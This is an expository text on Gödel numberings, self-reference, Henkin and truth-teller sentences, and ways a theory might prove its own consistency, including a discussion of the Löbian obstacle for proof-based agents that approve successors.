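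| Result | What the theory must represent on codes | Other assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal lemma | Self-substitution | None beyond basic logic |
| First theorem, Gödel's version | Self-substitution and the proof relation | ω-consistency |
| First theorem, Rosser's version | Self-substitution, the proof relation and negation | Consistency and an ordering of numerals |
| Second theorem | Self-substitution | Consistency and L1 to L3 |

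Self-substitution replaces x in a formula A(x) with the numeral of the formula's own code, giving the sentence A(⌜A⌝). A theory is ω-consistent if it never proves that some number has a property while also proving, for each particular number, that the number lacks that property. For the first incompleteness theorem, the formula for the proof relation must also be "clean", meaning that the theory proves ¬Proof(n, A) for every number n that is not the code of any proof. Sentence codes need not satisfy a similar condition.

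PA is consistent and L1 to L3 hold under the even-odd numbering, so the condition in the last row that fails must be the theory's ability to represent self-substitution. The row also shows why some numberings that Grabmayr would exclude are harmless. Suppose we shuffle the codes of the meaningless strings in a standard numbering in a way that no program can compute. Joining codes is no longer computable, but self-substitution involves only formulas, so the second theorem still holds.

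The second incompleteness theorem does not require different formulas to have different codes. If every formula has the code 0, self-substitution always produces 0, which any theory can represent. By L1, the theory then proves Prov(0), because it proves at least one formula and that formula has the code 0. Since ⊥ also has the code 0, a consistent theory cannot prove ¬Prov(⌜⊥⌝), so the theorem holds trivially.

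Popescu and Traytel also found a gap involving codes in Robert Jeroslow's well-known variant of the second theorem, which tried to avoid L2 by using a sentence provably equivalent to the provability of its own negation. Jeroslow's proof treats two sentences as one when they result from the same substitutions in a different order. These sentences are provably equivalent, but they are different strings and normally have different codes. No computable encoding could give all provably equivalent sentences the same code, because equivalence is usually undecidable. One way to close the gap is to assume that if the theory proves A ↔ B, it also proves □A → □B, but this brings back a weak form of L2.

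### An agent's encoding of itself

A running agent that reasons about arbitrary sentences has to compute their codes. It can then also compute self-substitution. Given the code of a formula, it searches through formulas until it finds the one with that code, inserts the numeral for the code into the formula and encodes the result. If the agent's theory is consistent and contains R, the theory can represent this computation. The second incompleteness theorem then applies to every provability formula that satisfies L1 to L3, so the agent cannot avoid the theorem by choosing a different computable encoding for itself.

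An agent with a partly computable numbering would be severely limited in other ways. Under the numbering where negation is not computable, it could form the code of A ∧ B but would have no general method for finding the code of ¬A, so it could not reliably state that one of its own beliefs is false.

If an agent handles only sentences of up to, say, 1,000 symbols, their even-odd codes fit into a finite table, and a program can look them up. The agent could then prove of each unprovable sentence in the table that its code is odd. But someone has to fill in the table, and no algorithm can do this for every length. The agent's proofs show only that certain numbers are odd. To conclude that its theory is consistent, it has to trust that whoever made the table classified 0 = S0 correctly, and it would find the same proofs if that person had been wrong.

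## Which self-referential sentences change their status with the coding?

Requiring a computable numbering ensures that Gödel's second theorem holds, but it doesn't settle the status of every self-referential sentence. Changing the code of one sentence can produce a sentence that states its own provability and that PA refutes. In *Self-Reference in Arithmetic I*, Halbach and Visser trace the status of such sentences to three choices: the numbering, the formula that expresses the property, and the method of making a sentence refer to itself. For some properties, but not all, every diagonal sentence has the same status whatever the method.

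### Henkin's question and Kreisel's reply

Henkin originally asked whether a formula with code q is provable or independent if it expresses that the formula with code q is provable. Halbach and Visser point out in *The Henkin Sentence* that this question leaves all three choices open, and that nobody at the time had reason to expect a single answer. They suspect that Henkin left out the option "refutable" because a theory that refuted the sentence would prove that something is unprovable, and so would prove its own consistency.

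A diagonal sentence need not refer to itself. For example, 0 = 0 is a diagonal sentence of Prov(x), because PA proves both 0 = 0 and Prov(⌜0 = 0⌝) and therefore proves them equivalent, but 0 = 0 is not about itself. Grabmayr, Halbach and Ye (2023), in *Varieties of Self-Reference in Metamathematics*, therefore use a stricter condition, the Kreisel–Henkin criterion. A sentence ascribes to itself the property expressed by A(x) if it has the form A(t), where t is a term without variables whose value is the code of A(t).

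Under the usual numberings, the basic language of arithmetic, with only 0, S, + and ×, has no term t whose value is the code of A(t). Suppose for now that PA also has function symbols for substitution and similar computable functions. If b is the code of A(sub(x, x)), then the value of the term sub(b̄, b̄) is the code of A(sub(b̄, b̄)), so this term can serve as t.

Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on the formula used for provability. He accepted any formula P(x) such that, for every number n, PA proves P(n̄) exactly when n is the code of a theorem. Henkin, who refereed the paper, suggested simpler examples than Kreisel's own. His refutable case starts from a formula Prov that meets Kreisel's condition:

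1. By the diagonal construction, there is a term t such that PA proves t = ⌜t ≠ t ∧ Prov(t)⌝.
2. Let Provₖ(x) be the formula x ≠ t ∧ Prov(x).
3. Putting t for x gives the sentence t ≠ t ∧ Prov(t), whose code is the value of t. So Provₖ(t) meets the Kreisel–Henkin criterion.
4. PA refutes this sentence, because t ≠ t is false.

Provₖ also meets Kreisel's condition. For any sentence other than Provₖ(t), PA proves that its code differs from t, so Provₖ and Prov agree on it. PA does not prove Provₖ(t) itself, and it refutes the claim that Provₖ holds of that sentence's code. A similar formula, x = t ∨ Prov(x), gives the Henkin sentence t = t ∨ Prov(t) when t is chosen to denote that sentence's code, and PA proves this sentence by logic alone.

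In a 1954 review, Henkin objected that a formula like the last one expresses "provable or equal to q", which is a different proposition from "provable" even though it is true of the same numbers. He wanted an intensional condition rather than Kreisel's extensional one.

Halbach and Visser credit Craig Smoryński with noticing a second peculiarity. The term t already occurs inside Provₖ, and the usual diagonal method would not have produced it. That method, applied to Provₖ, gives a different term s, and Provₖ(s) is the sentence s ≠ t ∧ Prov(s). PA proves s ≠ t, so it proves that Provₖ(s) is equivalent to Prov(s), which formalizes the claim that Provₖ(s) is provable. If Prov satisfies the Löb conditions, PA proves Provₖ(s) by Löb's theorem. So Provₖ has one Henkin sentence that PA refutes and another that it proves.

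Halbach's slides *Self-Reference in Arithmetic* (2021) give an example of the same effect that doesn't involve provability. Let (A) be the sentence "(A) = (A)" and (B) the sentence "(B) = (A)". Both seem to ascribe to themselves the property of being identical with (A), but (A) is true and (B) is false. (A) has a special status only because the property mentions it.

### Löb's answer

Löb's theorem settles Henkin's question for every formula that satisfies L1 to L3, regardless of how the diagonal sentence is found or whether it is about itself.

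Provₖ must therefore violate one of the conditions, and it violates L2. Let H be the refutable sentence Provₖ(t), and write □ₖ for provability in the sense of Provₖ. PA proves ⊥ → H, so it proves □ₖ(⊥ → H). With L2 it would also prove □ₖ⊥ → □ₖH. But PA refutes □ₖH, so it would prove ¬□ₖ⊥ and hence its own consistency. PA cannot rule out that it is inconsistent, in which case it would prove every sentence, including H, and Provₖ would wrongly leave H out.

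Halbach and Visser explain that Kreisel's answer works only if every formula that meets his condition expresses provability. Löb needed only the converse, that every formula that expresses provability meets his conditions, so it does not matter that x = x meets them too. Löb's answer is much easier to defend because Henkin's objection about meaning does not affect it.

Kreisel was nevertheless right that the choice of formula alone can determine the Henkin sentence's status, if the formula only has to meet his own condition. Halbach reports that Visser found a formula meeting this condition for which even the usual diagonal method gives a refutable Henkin sentence. Lavinia Picollo found one for which the resulting sentence is neither provable nor refutable.

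### Changing the code of one sentence

Grabmayr and colleagues obtain a refutable Henkin sentence by changing the numbering and keeping the provability formula fixed. They start with a standard numbering in which every code is a positive even number, and an ordinary provability formula Prov for it. PA proves ¬Prov(n̄) for every odd n, since no odd number is a code. They then give the sentence Prov(1̄) the code 1 and leave all other codes unchanged.

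Under the new numbering, Prov(1̄) is about the sentence with code 1, which is Prov(1̄) itself. PA refutes it, as before. The formula still meets Kreisel's condition, because PA does not prove the only sentence whose code changed.

The new numbering is computable, so requiring computability does not exclude it, as it would the even-odd numbering under which PA proves its own consistency. Löb's theorem still holds. Prov no longer satisfies L2 because, like Provₖ, it leaves out one sentence that an inconsistent theory would prove. A formula written for one numbering can thus stop being a good provability predicate when a single code changes. Translating the formula along with the codes restores the Löb conditions.

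### Systematic and accidental self-reference

In all these examples, the sentence seems to be refutable only because of arbitrary choices in the set-up. Grabmayr and colleagues try to make this idea precise with two constraints, one on the method of self-reference and one on the names of expressions.

The constraint on the method is uniformity. A uniform method builds the term t from A(x) by a fixed series of basic steps, the same for every formula. The permitted steps include substituting a term into a formula, taking the name of an expression, and applying a connective, function symbol or predicate. Gödel's method is uniform:

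A(x) ↦ A(sub(x, x)) ↦ b̄ ↦ sub(b̄, b̄),

where b̄ is the same numeral as before. None of the steps depends on what A looks like. A method that returns Henkin's special t for Provₖ and Gödel's term for every other formula is not uniform.

Using a uniform method to construct a self-referential sentence does not settle its status if the numbering is strange. Suppose the language has a function symbol g such that, for every formula A(x) with code n, the value of g(n̄) is the code of A(g(n̄)). Going from A to g(n̄) is a uniform method. Let the numbering assign the code 0 to the formula x ≠ g(0) ∧ Prov(x). The method then returns g(0), and the resulting Henkin sentence is g(0) ≠ g(0) ∧ Prov(g(0)), which PA refutes because of the first conjunct. The definitions of g, Prov and the numbering depend on one another, but the recursion theorem guarantees that suitable definitions exist.

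This formula contains its own name, 0. The constraint on names excludes such cases. Here, expression A points to expression B if A contains the name of something that has B as a part. Grabmayr and colleagues require this relation to be well-founded, which means that there are no infinite chains, including loops, in which each expression points to the next.

They justify the requirement by comparing codes with quotation. A quotation with its marks is longer than the text it quotes, so a series of quotations within quotations has to end. They show that several other ways of naming expressions, such as spelling them out letter by letter, are also well-founded, as are monotonic numberings with standard numerals.

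Together the two constraints exclude Henkin's construction. Any term that a uniform method produces for A must point, directly or through other expressions, to a sentence or formula of the form A(s). If A already contained the term, A(s) would contain it too, and the term would point to itself. Excluding only loops would not be enough, because Grabmayr and colleagues also construct an infinite series of provability formulas, each of which contains the term for the next, and all of these formulas have refutable Henkin sentences.

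The recoded sentence Prov(1̄) fails the test because it contains the numeral of its own code. Grabmayr and colleagues avoid this by using a different odd number and writing it as a sum of ones instead of a numeral. Naming is then well-founded, but no uniform method produces that term.

Grabmayr and colleagues acknowledge that the constraints still allow some odd cases. Let f be a computable function that maps every number to itself, except for one sentence's code, which it maps to 0. With a suitable choice of that sentence, the formula f(x) ≠ 0 ∧ Prov(x) has a refutable Henkin sentence under a standard numbering and a uniform method. The oddity here comes from the formula, which they require only to satisfy Kreisel's condition. The Löb conditions would exclude it.

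### Gödel sentences and truth-tellers

A Gödel sentence is a diagonal sentence of ¬Prov(x), meaning a sentence G for which PA proves G ↔ ¬□G. If Prov satisfies the Löb conditions, PA proves that all Gödel sentences are equivalent, because it proves each one equivalent to the consistency sentence ¬□⊥.

1. PA proves ⊥ → G, so by L1 and L2 it proves □⊥ → □G. Therefore ¬□G, and with it G, implies ¬□⊥.
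2. PA proves G → ¬□G, so it proves □G → □¬□G. By L3 it also proves □G → □□G. Together these give □G → □⊥.
3. So ¬□⊥ implies ¬□G, which is equivalent to G.

Logicians can therefore speak of "the" Gödel sentence when only its provability matters. Grabmayr and colleagues warn against reading more into the phrase, because provably equivalent sentences can still be different sentences. All theorems of PA, for example, are provably equivalent.

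Truth behaves differently. Despite Tarski's theorem, arithmetical formulas can define truth for limited classes of sentences. A Σ₁ sentence states that some number passes a test that a program can always complete, and a Π₁ sentence states that every number passes such a test. A truth predicate for Σ₁ is a formula Tr(x) such that PA proves Tr(⌜A⌝) ↔ A for every Σ₁ sentence A. Some of these predicates are themselves Σ₁.

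A truth-teller is a sentence that states its own truth. By the definition of Tr, every Σ₁ sentence is a diagonal sentence of Tr(x), including 0 = 0 and 0 = S0. Any property that all diagonal sentences of Tr share must therefore hold of every Σ₁ sentence. So it makes sense to ask whether "the" truth-teller is provable only for a particular sentence.

For the natural choice of Tr and a monotonic numbering, Halbach states that PA refutes the Σ₁ truth-teller and proves its Π₁ counterpart. The refutation runs roughly as follows. A number y is evidence for a Σ₁ sentence if it encodes a number z together with a calculation showing that z passes the sentence's test. The Σ₁ truth-teller states that there is evidence for it. If y were the smallest evidence for the truth-teller, the z it encodes would also be evidence for it, and z is smaller than y because the calculation contains the numeral for z.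 So there is no smallest evidence, and therefore none at all. The Π₁ truth-teller states that it has no counterexample, and the same argument shows that this is true.

Another reasonable formula reverses the result for Σ₁. IΣ₁ is the weaker theory that restricts PA's induction principle to Σ₁ formulas. McGee observed that provability in IΣ₁ is a truth predicate for Σ₁ sentences in PA, because PA can show that IΣ₁ proves exactly the true ones. The truth-teller built from this formula by the usual method is a Henkin sentence for IΣ₁, so it is provable by Löb's theorem. The two formulas therefore yield truth-tellers with opposite status, even though PA proves the formulas equivalent for every Σ₁ sentence and both truth-tellers use the standard method of self-reference. Uniformity and well-founded naming do not remove this difference.

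Halbach and Visser suggest that Henkin's question may be the exception among problems of this kind in having such a robust answer.

### Formulas that contain the numerals of their own codes

Gödel's sentence describes the result of a substitution, and that result is the sentence itself. Gödel remarked in a footnote that it turns out to be so only afterwards and "so to speak by chance". Kripke (2020), in *Gödel's Theorem and Direct Self-Reference*, shows that a sentence can refer to itself without such a description. If we give the name "Jack" to the words "Jack is short", the sentence is about itself. Arithmetic can imitate this with a self-referential numbering, under which, for every property A, some formula applies A to the numeral of its own code.

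Kripke begins with the prime-power numbering but uses 3 as the smallest prime, so that all codes are odd. Next he lists all formulas with at most one free variable as A₁(x), A₂(x) and so on. For each n, let kₙ be the old code of the formula

there is an x such that x = n̄ and Aₙ(x).

The number 2kₙ is even, so it is not yet in use. Kripke makes it the new code of the formula

there is an x such that x = 2kₙ and Aₙ(x),

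in which the standard numeral for 2kₙ appears. All other formulas keep their old codes. If Aₙ expresses unprovability under the new numbering, this formula is a Gödel sentence, and the first incompleteness theorem follows without the diagonal lemma. A program can translate between the two numberings in both directions.

Kripke finds it more natural to keep a standard numbering and add new constants a₁, a₂ and so on to the language, each with an axiom stating that aᵢ equals the code of Aᵢ(aᵢ). These constants are new names for particular numbers, so the axioms prove nothing new in the original language.

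### Which conditions exclude built-in self-reference?

Logicians have often dismissed self-referential numberings as contrived because the known examples were not monotonic. With standard numerals, this objection applies to all self-referential numberings, because none can be monotonic. Suppose a monotonic numbering gives A(n̄) the code n. The numeral n̄ contains the n shorter numerals from 0 upwards, whose codes are strictly increasing, so its own code is at least n. But A(n̄) contains n̄ as a proper part, so its code must be greater than n, which is a contradiction.

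After a talk by Visser in 2018, Joel Hamkins asked whether the argument also covers efficient numerals. It does not, because these have far fewer parts than the numbers they name. Grabmayr and Visser construct a monotonic numbering that is self-referential for efficient numerals. They list all expressions that may contain a placeholder c and treat the kth one, counting from 0, as follows:

1. Replace c with the efficient numeral for 2ᵏ⁺⁴.
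2. Reserve the unused codes up to 2ᵏ⁺⁴. From k = 1 on, there are 2ᵏ⁺³ of these.
3. Give the last of them to the new expression and its parts, with smaller parts first. At most 3k + 12 expressions need codes at this stage, so there is enough room.
4. Fill the codes before these with standard numerals that have no code yet.

If the expression contained c, it now has the code 2ᵏ⁺⁴, which is the number that it names.

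Halbach proposed a stronger condition based on the comparison with quotation. A numbering is strongly monotonic if it is monotonic and the numeral for an expression's code always has a greater code than the expression itself. This excludes self-referential numberings. If A(n̄) had the code n, the code of n̄ would have to be greater than n, but monotonicity rules this out because n̄ is part of A(n̄).

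A formula can name its own code with a term that is not a numeral. Grabmayr and Visser construct a strongly monotonic numbering for efficient numerals under which, for every formula A(x), there is a number n such that the sentence A(n̄ × n̄) has the code n². The language needs no function symbols beyond S, + and ×.

To exclude this as well, one can require that a term's code never be smaller than its value. Ordinary numberings that list strings by length meet this condition, but it also excludes a numbering that Grabmayr and Visser consider reasonable. That numbering lists strings by length after abbreviating repeated parts, so that t × t takes only slightly more space than t. If we start with 2 and square it m times, the abbreviated term has a length proportional to m, but its value is 2 to the power 2ᵐ, which exceeds the code for large m.

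| Condition on the numbering | Can a formula contain the numeral of its own code? | Can it contain any term for its own code? |
|---|---|---|
| Computable | Yes | Yes |
| Monotonic, with standard numerals | No | Yes |
| Monotonic, with efficient numerals | Yes | Yes |
| Strongly monotonic, with efficient numerals | No | Yes |
| Monotonic, with no term's code below its value | No | No |

The table applies to the basic language of arithmetic. Grabmayr and Visser conclude from these results that either reasonable numberings have to meet stricter conditions than logicians usually impose, or the basic language can already express genuine self-reference. They do not choose between the two, and they regard the published arguments for the various conditions as very thin.

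### Truth theories whose consistency depends on the coding

The choice of condition matters for theories that take truth as a basic notion. Such a theory adds a new predicate T to arithmetic, with axioms for it. Two plausible principles are:

- **Negation.** T(⌜¬A⌝) ↔ ¬T(⌜A⌝), for every sentence A.
- **Disquotation.** T(⌜T(t)⌝) ↔ T(t), for every term t without variables.

In English these principles lead to a contradiction through the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true". In arithmetic the argument needs a term t whose value is the code of ¬T(t). Given such a term:

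1. T(t) is equivalent to T(⌜¬T(t)⌝), since t names that sentence.
2. By the negation principle, this is equivalent to ¬T(⌜T(t)⌝).
3. By disquotation, this is equivalent to ¬T(t).

In the basic language, a term t that makes T(t) equivalent to its own negation exists under some numberings but not others. Grabmayr and Visser add the two principles to the weak arithmetic R. The resulting theory is inconsistent under their strongly monotonic numbering, but by a theorem of Richard Heck it is consistent under numberings that give every term a code at least as large as its value.

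In the consistent case, the diagonal lemma still gives a sentence L that is provably equivalent to ¬T(⌜L⌝), but this does not restore the contradiction. In the basic language, L begins with "there is a y such that", and neither principle connects the truth of such a sentence with the truth of its parts.

Restricting disquotation to numerals of codes does not remove the dependence on the numbering. The weaker theory is consistent under some strongly monotonic numberings, even with extra function symbols in the language, but inconsistent under the monotonic numbering in which formulas contain their own efficient numerals. For this reason, Grabmayr and Visser doubt that such theories faithfully represent informal reasoning about truth. Anyone who proposes such a theory has to specify the numbering, the numerals and the function symbols along with the axioms.

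### A test for stability

These cases suggest a test for claims about "the" sentence that ascribes a property to itself. Such a claim is stable if every diagonal sentence of every suitable formula for the property has the same status, under every reasonable numbering. Claims about provability pass if "suitable" means satisfying the Löb conditions. Claims about truth for Σ₁ sentences fail because the diagonal sentences include both 0 = 0 and 0 = S0.

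Even if a formula's diagonal sentences all have the same status under one numbering, that status can change under another. For example, the diagonal sentences of "x is even" state that their own code is even. Under the prime-power numbering that starts with 2, all codes are even, so PA proves every one of these sentences. If the primes start with 3, all codes are odd, so PA refutes every one. In both cases, the sentences agree only because all codes have the same parity.

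The test requires a general proof, such as Löb's. Checking sentences one at a time won't work, because no algorithm decides whether a given sentence is a diagonal sentence of a given formula. If a property fails the test, the sentences that uniform methods produce may still agree, but McGee's example shows that they can also disagree. A designer whose agent acts on a sentence about its own provability can therefore choose any convenient diagonal sentence, provided the Löb conditions hold. If the agent acts on a sentence about its own truth, the designer has to fix the formula, the numbering and the construction before asking what the agent will prove.

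## Can an agent prove itself consistent by describing itself differently?

An agent that builds a successor needs some reason to trust it. If both reason in PA, a proof that PA is consistent would give part of that reason, but PA cannot prove the usual consistency sentence under any computable numbering. This result depends on how the sentence describes the axioms, how much arithmetic the theory contains, and what counts as a proof. Changing one of these can let a theory prove its own consistency in some sense, though not always one that an agent can use.

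### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a self-modifying agent that acts only on proofs. It has a goal G, and it takes an action b only after proving in its theory, here PA, that b leads to G, written b → G. Suppose it considers building a faster successor with the same goal, theory and rule. It doesn't know which action the successor will choose, so it has to approve the successor on general grounds:

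1. From the successor's code, the agent proves that if the successor takes action b, then □(b → G).
2. It wants to conclude that if the successor takes action b, then G.
3. For this it needs □(b → G) → (b → G), for every action b that the successor might take.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this only if it already proves b → G.

The agent would therefore have to check every possible action in advance, which is the work it wanted to hand over to its successor. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle. The agent also cannot prove that the successor's theory has no proof in favour of some bad action, because such a proof would also prove PA consistent.

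A stronger theory only postpones the problem. If an agent uses PA plus □A → A for every sentence A, it can approve a successor that uses PA. But that successor cannot approve another PA agent, so each generation needs a weaker theory than the one before. If a designer strengthens PA in this way a hundred times, the added strength runs out after a hundred generations.

Consistency, or □⊥ → ⊥, is only a small part of the missing trust, but it would be enough for some goals. Suppose the goal is that a machine never enters a forbidden state, and a program can simulate the machine. Then b → G is a Π₁ sentence, meaning that it says every number passes a certain test. If such a sentence were false, some number would fail the test, and PA could verify the failure and prove the sentence's negation. So if PA is consistent, every Π₁ sentence it proves is true. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby,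 2025) uses the general fact that a theory's consistency is equivalent to the truth of all the Π₁ sentences it proves. An agent that could prove PA consistent could therefore approve PA-based successors for goals of this kind.

### Feferman's description of the axioms

Solomon Feferman's *Arithmetization of metamathematics in a general setting* (1960) keeps the numbering ordinary and changes the formula that lists the axioms. Let Ax(x) be the usual formula for "x is the code of an axiom of PA". Feferman's version, Ax\*(x), adds a condition:

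x is the code of an axiom of PA, and no proof of ⊥ uses only axioms with codes up to x.

If PA is consistent, the added condition always holds, so the two formulas are true of the same numbers. Write □\*A for "A has a proof from axioms that satisfy Ax\*", and call such a proof a starred proof. As *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) explains, this predicate has the same extension as ordinary provability, yet PA proves the consistency sentence ¬□\*⊥. The proof is short:

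1. Suppose that there is a starred proof of ⊥.
2. It uses finitely many axioms. Let m be the largest of their codes.
3. Since m satisfies Ax\*, no proof of ⊥ uses only axioms with codes up to m.
4. But the supposed proof uses only such axioms, which is a contradiction.

If the supposed proof used no axioms, it would derive ⊥ from logic alone, and PA can prove that this is impossible.

The argument doesn't depend on anything specific to PA's axioms. It would still work if someone added 0 = 1 to the list, because Ax\* would leave out 0 = 1 and every axiom with a larger code. PA proves only that its list of axioms is consistent up to the point, if any, where the list becomes inconsistent.

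Since PA proves ¬□\*⊥, at least one Löb condition must fail for □\*. Cheng (2020) notes in *On the Depth of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem* that PA proves the consistency of each finite set of its own axioms. PA can therefore show that any particular axiom satisfies Ax\*, so L1 holds. L2 holds because joining two proofs adds no axioms. So L3 must fail.

Ordinary provability satisfies L3 because □A is a Σ₁ sentence and PA proves B → □B for every Σ₁ sentence B. *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem* (2019) describes L3 as a special case of this fact. But □\*A also includes a condition on all proofs from certain axioms, so it is not Σ₁ in form.

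To see how L3 can fail, suppose PA's axioms become inconsistent somewhere in the list, which PA cannot rule out. Ax\* then describes a finite theory F, the longest consistent initial part of the list. Let A be the conjunction of F's axioms. F proves A, so □\*A holds. For □\*□\*A to hold, F would have to prove that A follows from a consistent initial part of the list. F would then prove its own consistency, which the ordinary second theorem rules out. So PA cannot prove that □\*A → □\*□\*A holds for all A.

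Even so, □\* supports some trust. *Finite Kripke models and provability interpretations in quantified modal logic* (2026) cites Feferman's theorem that predicates built in this way satisfy L1, L2 and the rule for Σ₁ sentences. PA therefore proves B → □\*B for every Σ₁ sentence B. Suppose a false Π₁ sentence had a starred proof. Its negation, a true Σ₁ sentence, would also have a starred proof, and by L2 so would ⊥. PA proves that ⊥ has no starred proof, so it proves □\*A → A for every Π₁ sentence A. If the agent's goal is that something never happens, it can approve a successor that acts only on starred proofs.

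That successor is hard to build. To recognise a starred proof, it would have to establish that the axioms used are consistent, which no finite search for contradictions can do. It could instead accept a PA proof of their consistency, but then the agent would have to trust the successor's PA proofs, as before. The agent also cannot prove that every ordinary proof is a starred one. If it could, PA would prove □⊥ → □\*⊥, and since PA refutes □\*⊥, PA would prove its own consistency in the ordinary sense.

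In *My route to arithmetization*, Feferman recalls using the formula for a different purpose, to show that PA can interpret PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent".

### Willard's self-verifying theories

A theory can also have its own consistency as an axiom. The diagonal lemma lets us write a sentence stating that no contradiction follows from certain axioms together with the sentence itself. If we add such a sentence to PA, the new theory proves its own consistency, so by the second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent. Willard (2020), in *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem*, describes weaker theories that remain consistent with such an axiom.

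A theory proves an operation total if it proves that the operation always has a value. PA proves this for successor, addition and multiplication. Willard's main examples prove it for addition but not for multiplication, which they express as a relation using division. For positive x and y, x × y = z means that z ÷ x, rounded down, is y, while (z − 1) ÷ x, rounded down, is less than y. For example, 3 × 4 = 12 because 12 ÷ 3 is 4 and 11 ÷ 3 rounds down to 3. Such a theory can verify any particular product but cannot prove that every two numbers have a product.

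For any suitable theory β, Willard defines a theory IS(β) with four groups of axioms:

- Definitions of 0, 1, addition and doubling, which provide a short name for every number.
- A finite set of axioms that proves every true sentence in which all quantifiers are bounded.
- For each Π₁ sentence A, an axiom which states that if β proves A, then A.
- An axiom which states that no Π₁ sentence and its negation both have proofs from all these axioms, including this one.

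Willard proved that IS(β) is consistent whenever β's axioms are true, provided that proofs are semantic tableaux. To prove a sentence by tableau, we start with its negation and break it into simpler parts, branching where there are alternatives, until every branch contains a contradiction. Tableau proofs don't use modus ponens, the rule that infers B from A and A → B. With this definition of proof, IS(PA) proves all of PA's Π₁ theorems as well as its own consistency.

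Multiplication matters because it lets numbers grow quickly. Start with 2. Doubling it n times gives 2ⁿ⁺¹, which has n + 2 binary digits, while squaring it n times gives 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which has 2ⁿ + 1. For n = 20, the first number has 22 digits and the second has 1,048,577. The theory can define either number in only about n steps. The diagonal argument behind the second theorem requires a number large enough to encode a proof that refers to the number's own definition. Squaring produces such numbers, but doubling adds only about one digit per step, which is too few to encode the steps. This is Willard's informal explanation of a much longer proof.

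The result also depends on the proof calculus. Suppose we allow A ∨ ¬A, the law of excluded middle, as an axiom anywhere in a tableau. It was already provable, so the set of theorems stays the same, but some proofs become much shorter. Given proofs of A and A → B, we can now prove B by starting with ¬B, adding A ∨ ¬A, and splitting into two branches. The proof of A → B closes the branch with A, and the proof of A closes the branch with ¬A. The new proof is about as long as the other two together, as it would be with modus ponens. Willard shows that allowing this axiom makes IS(β) inconsistent if β proves the usual laws of addition and multiplication.

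Willard's *On the Significance of Self-Justifying Axiom Systems* (2013) places these results among others on both sides of the boundary. Here, a "Hilbert-style" calculus is one with modus ponens, and "lemmas" are intermediate results that later parts of a tableau proof may use.

| Operations proved total | Form of proof | Can a consistent theory prove its own consistency? |
|---|---|---|
| None, not even successor | Hilbert-style | Some can |
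| Successor | Hilbert-style | No natural theory can |
| Successor and addition | Tableau, with lemmas up to Σ₁ or Π₁ | Some can |
| Successor and addition | Tableau, with lemmas one level more complex | No, for the systems studied |
| All three | Tableau | Most cannot |
| All three | Herbrand-style | Some can |

Herbrand-style proofs can be exponentially longer than tableau proofs, which is why a system can include multiplication and still prove itself consistent under the Herbrand-style definition of proof. For PA, the choice between these calculi makes no difference, because PA can prove that they have the same theorems.

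An agent that uses IS(PA) can prove its own consistency in one line by citing the axiom that asserts it. The evidence for that axiom is Willard's theorem that IS(PA) is consistent if PA is. PA can prove this theorem, but it cannot prove that PA is consistent.

Whether the agent can approve a successor depends on the successor's theory. The third group of axioms lets it trust a PA-based successor for Π₁ goals, because its designer assumed that PA's Π₁ theorems are true. For A = (0 = 1), the axiom states that PA is consistent. These axioms do not cover a successor that uses IS(PA) itself. The agent could try the earlier argument that a consistent theory proves only true Π₁ sentences, but that argument requires a proof of the negation of each false Π₁ sentence. If w is the number that fails the test, the proof may need a line for every number up to w, so its code may be roughly 2ʷ. A theory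 that proves only addition total cannot prove that such a code always exists.

Improving the proof search can also cause a problem. A successor that uses modus ponens can keep the old axiom about tableau proofs, but it becomes inconsistent if it adds a similar axiom about its own new method.

### Artemov's consistency scheme

Sergei Artemov keeps the usual axioms, arithmetic and calculus but does not express consistency as a single sentence. Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, represents it as a scheme, an infinite series of sentences C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on, where C(n) states that n is not the code of a PA proof of ⊥. PA proves each of these by checking n. To prove the scheme as a whole, Artemov requires a *selector proof*, which has two parts:

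- The selector is a program s that computes a PA proof of C(n) from any n.
- The verifier is a single PA proof of "for every x, s(x) is a proof of C(x)".

Given a PA proof D, Artemov's selector finds a number n such that D uses only the first n axioms, constructs PA's proof that these axioms are consistent, and derives that D does not prove ⊥. The consistency proof relies on truth predicates for sentences of limited complexity. By Tarski's theorem, no single truth predicate covers all sentences, so the selector uses different ones as D becomes more complex. PA can prove that this method works for every D.

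Artemov argues that mathematicians already accept such proofs. To show that the product of two polynomials is a polynomial, they explain how to compute the coefficients and prove the resulting equation for any given pair. Artemov also claims that the usual consistency sentence is too strong. By the second incompleteness theorem, PA has models in which that sentence is false, but the "proof of ⊥" in such a model is a nonstandard element that codes no finite proof. Adding the usual sentence to PA gives new theorems, while adding the scheme does not.

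This argument would apply to every universal statement of arithmetic, not only consistency, because they all range over nonstandard elements in such models. Yet mathematicians read the theorem that there are infinitely many primes as a claim about ordinary numbers. If we read the usual consistency sentence the same way, it means that no finite proof ends in ⊥. Artemov accepts the single sentence when PA proves it, because it implies every instance. He objects to inferring from its unprovability that PA cannot establish the scheme.

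### Objections to the scheme

Heck (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, objects that even inconsistent theories pass this kind of test. Let T be any theory that contains basic arithmetic, and let n be any number. If n is not the code of a T-proof of ⊥, T can prove this by checking n. If n is the code of such a proof, T proves everything, including the false statement that n is not the code of one. Either way, T proves that n is not the code of a T-proof of ⊥. A theory much weaker than PA can carry out this argument for all n, even when T is PA + (0 = 1).

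Heck compares this with Rosser provability, which counts a proof of a sentence only if there is no earlier proof of its negation. An inconsistent theory can be provably consistent in Rosser's sense if its first proof of 0 ≠ 1 comes before its first proof of 0 = 1.

Artemov (2019) replied that Heck had criticised a notion that Artemov's own paper rejected. Heck (2019) responded that Artemov's informal proof, once formalised, proves the sentence that Heck had analysed. The 2024 paper addresses the problem by discussing a "fake" selector. If x is a proof of ⊥, this selector extends x to a proof that x is not a proof of ⊥. Otherwise, it checks x in the ordinary way. It meets the formal definition of a selector proof of the scheme, but Artemov denies that it proves consistency, because its output need not be a genuine argument that x contains no contradiction.

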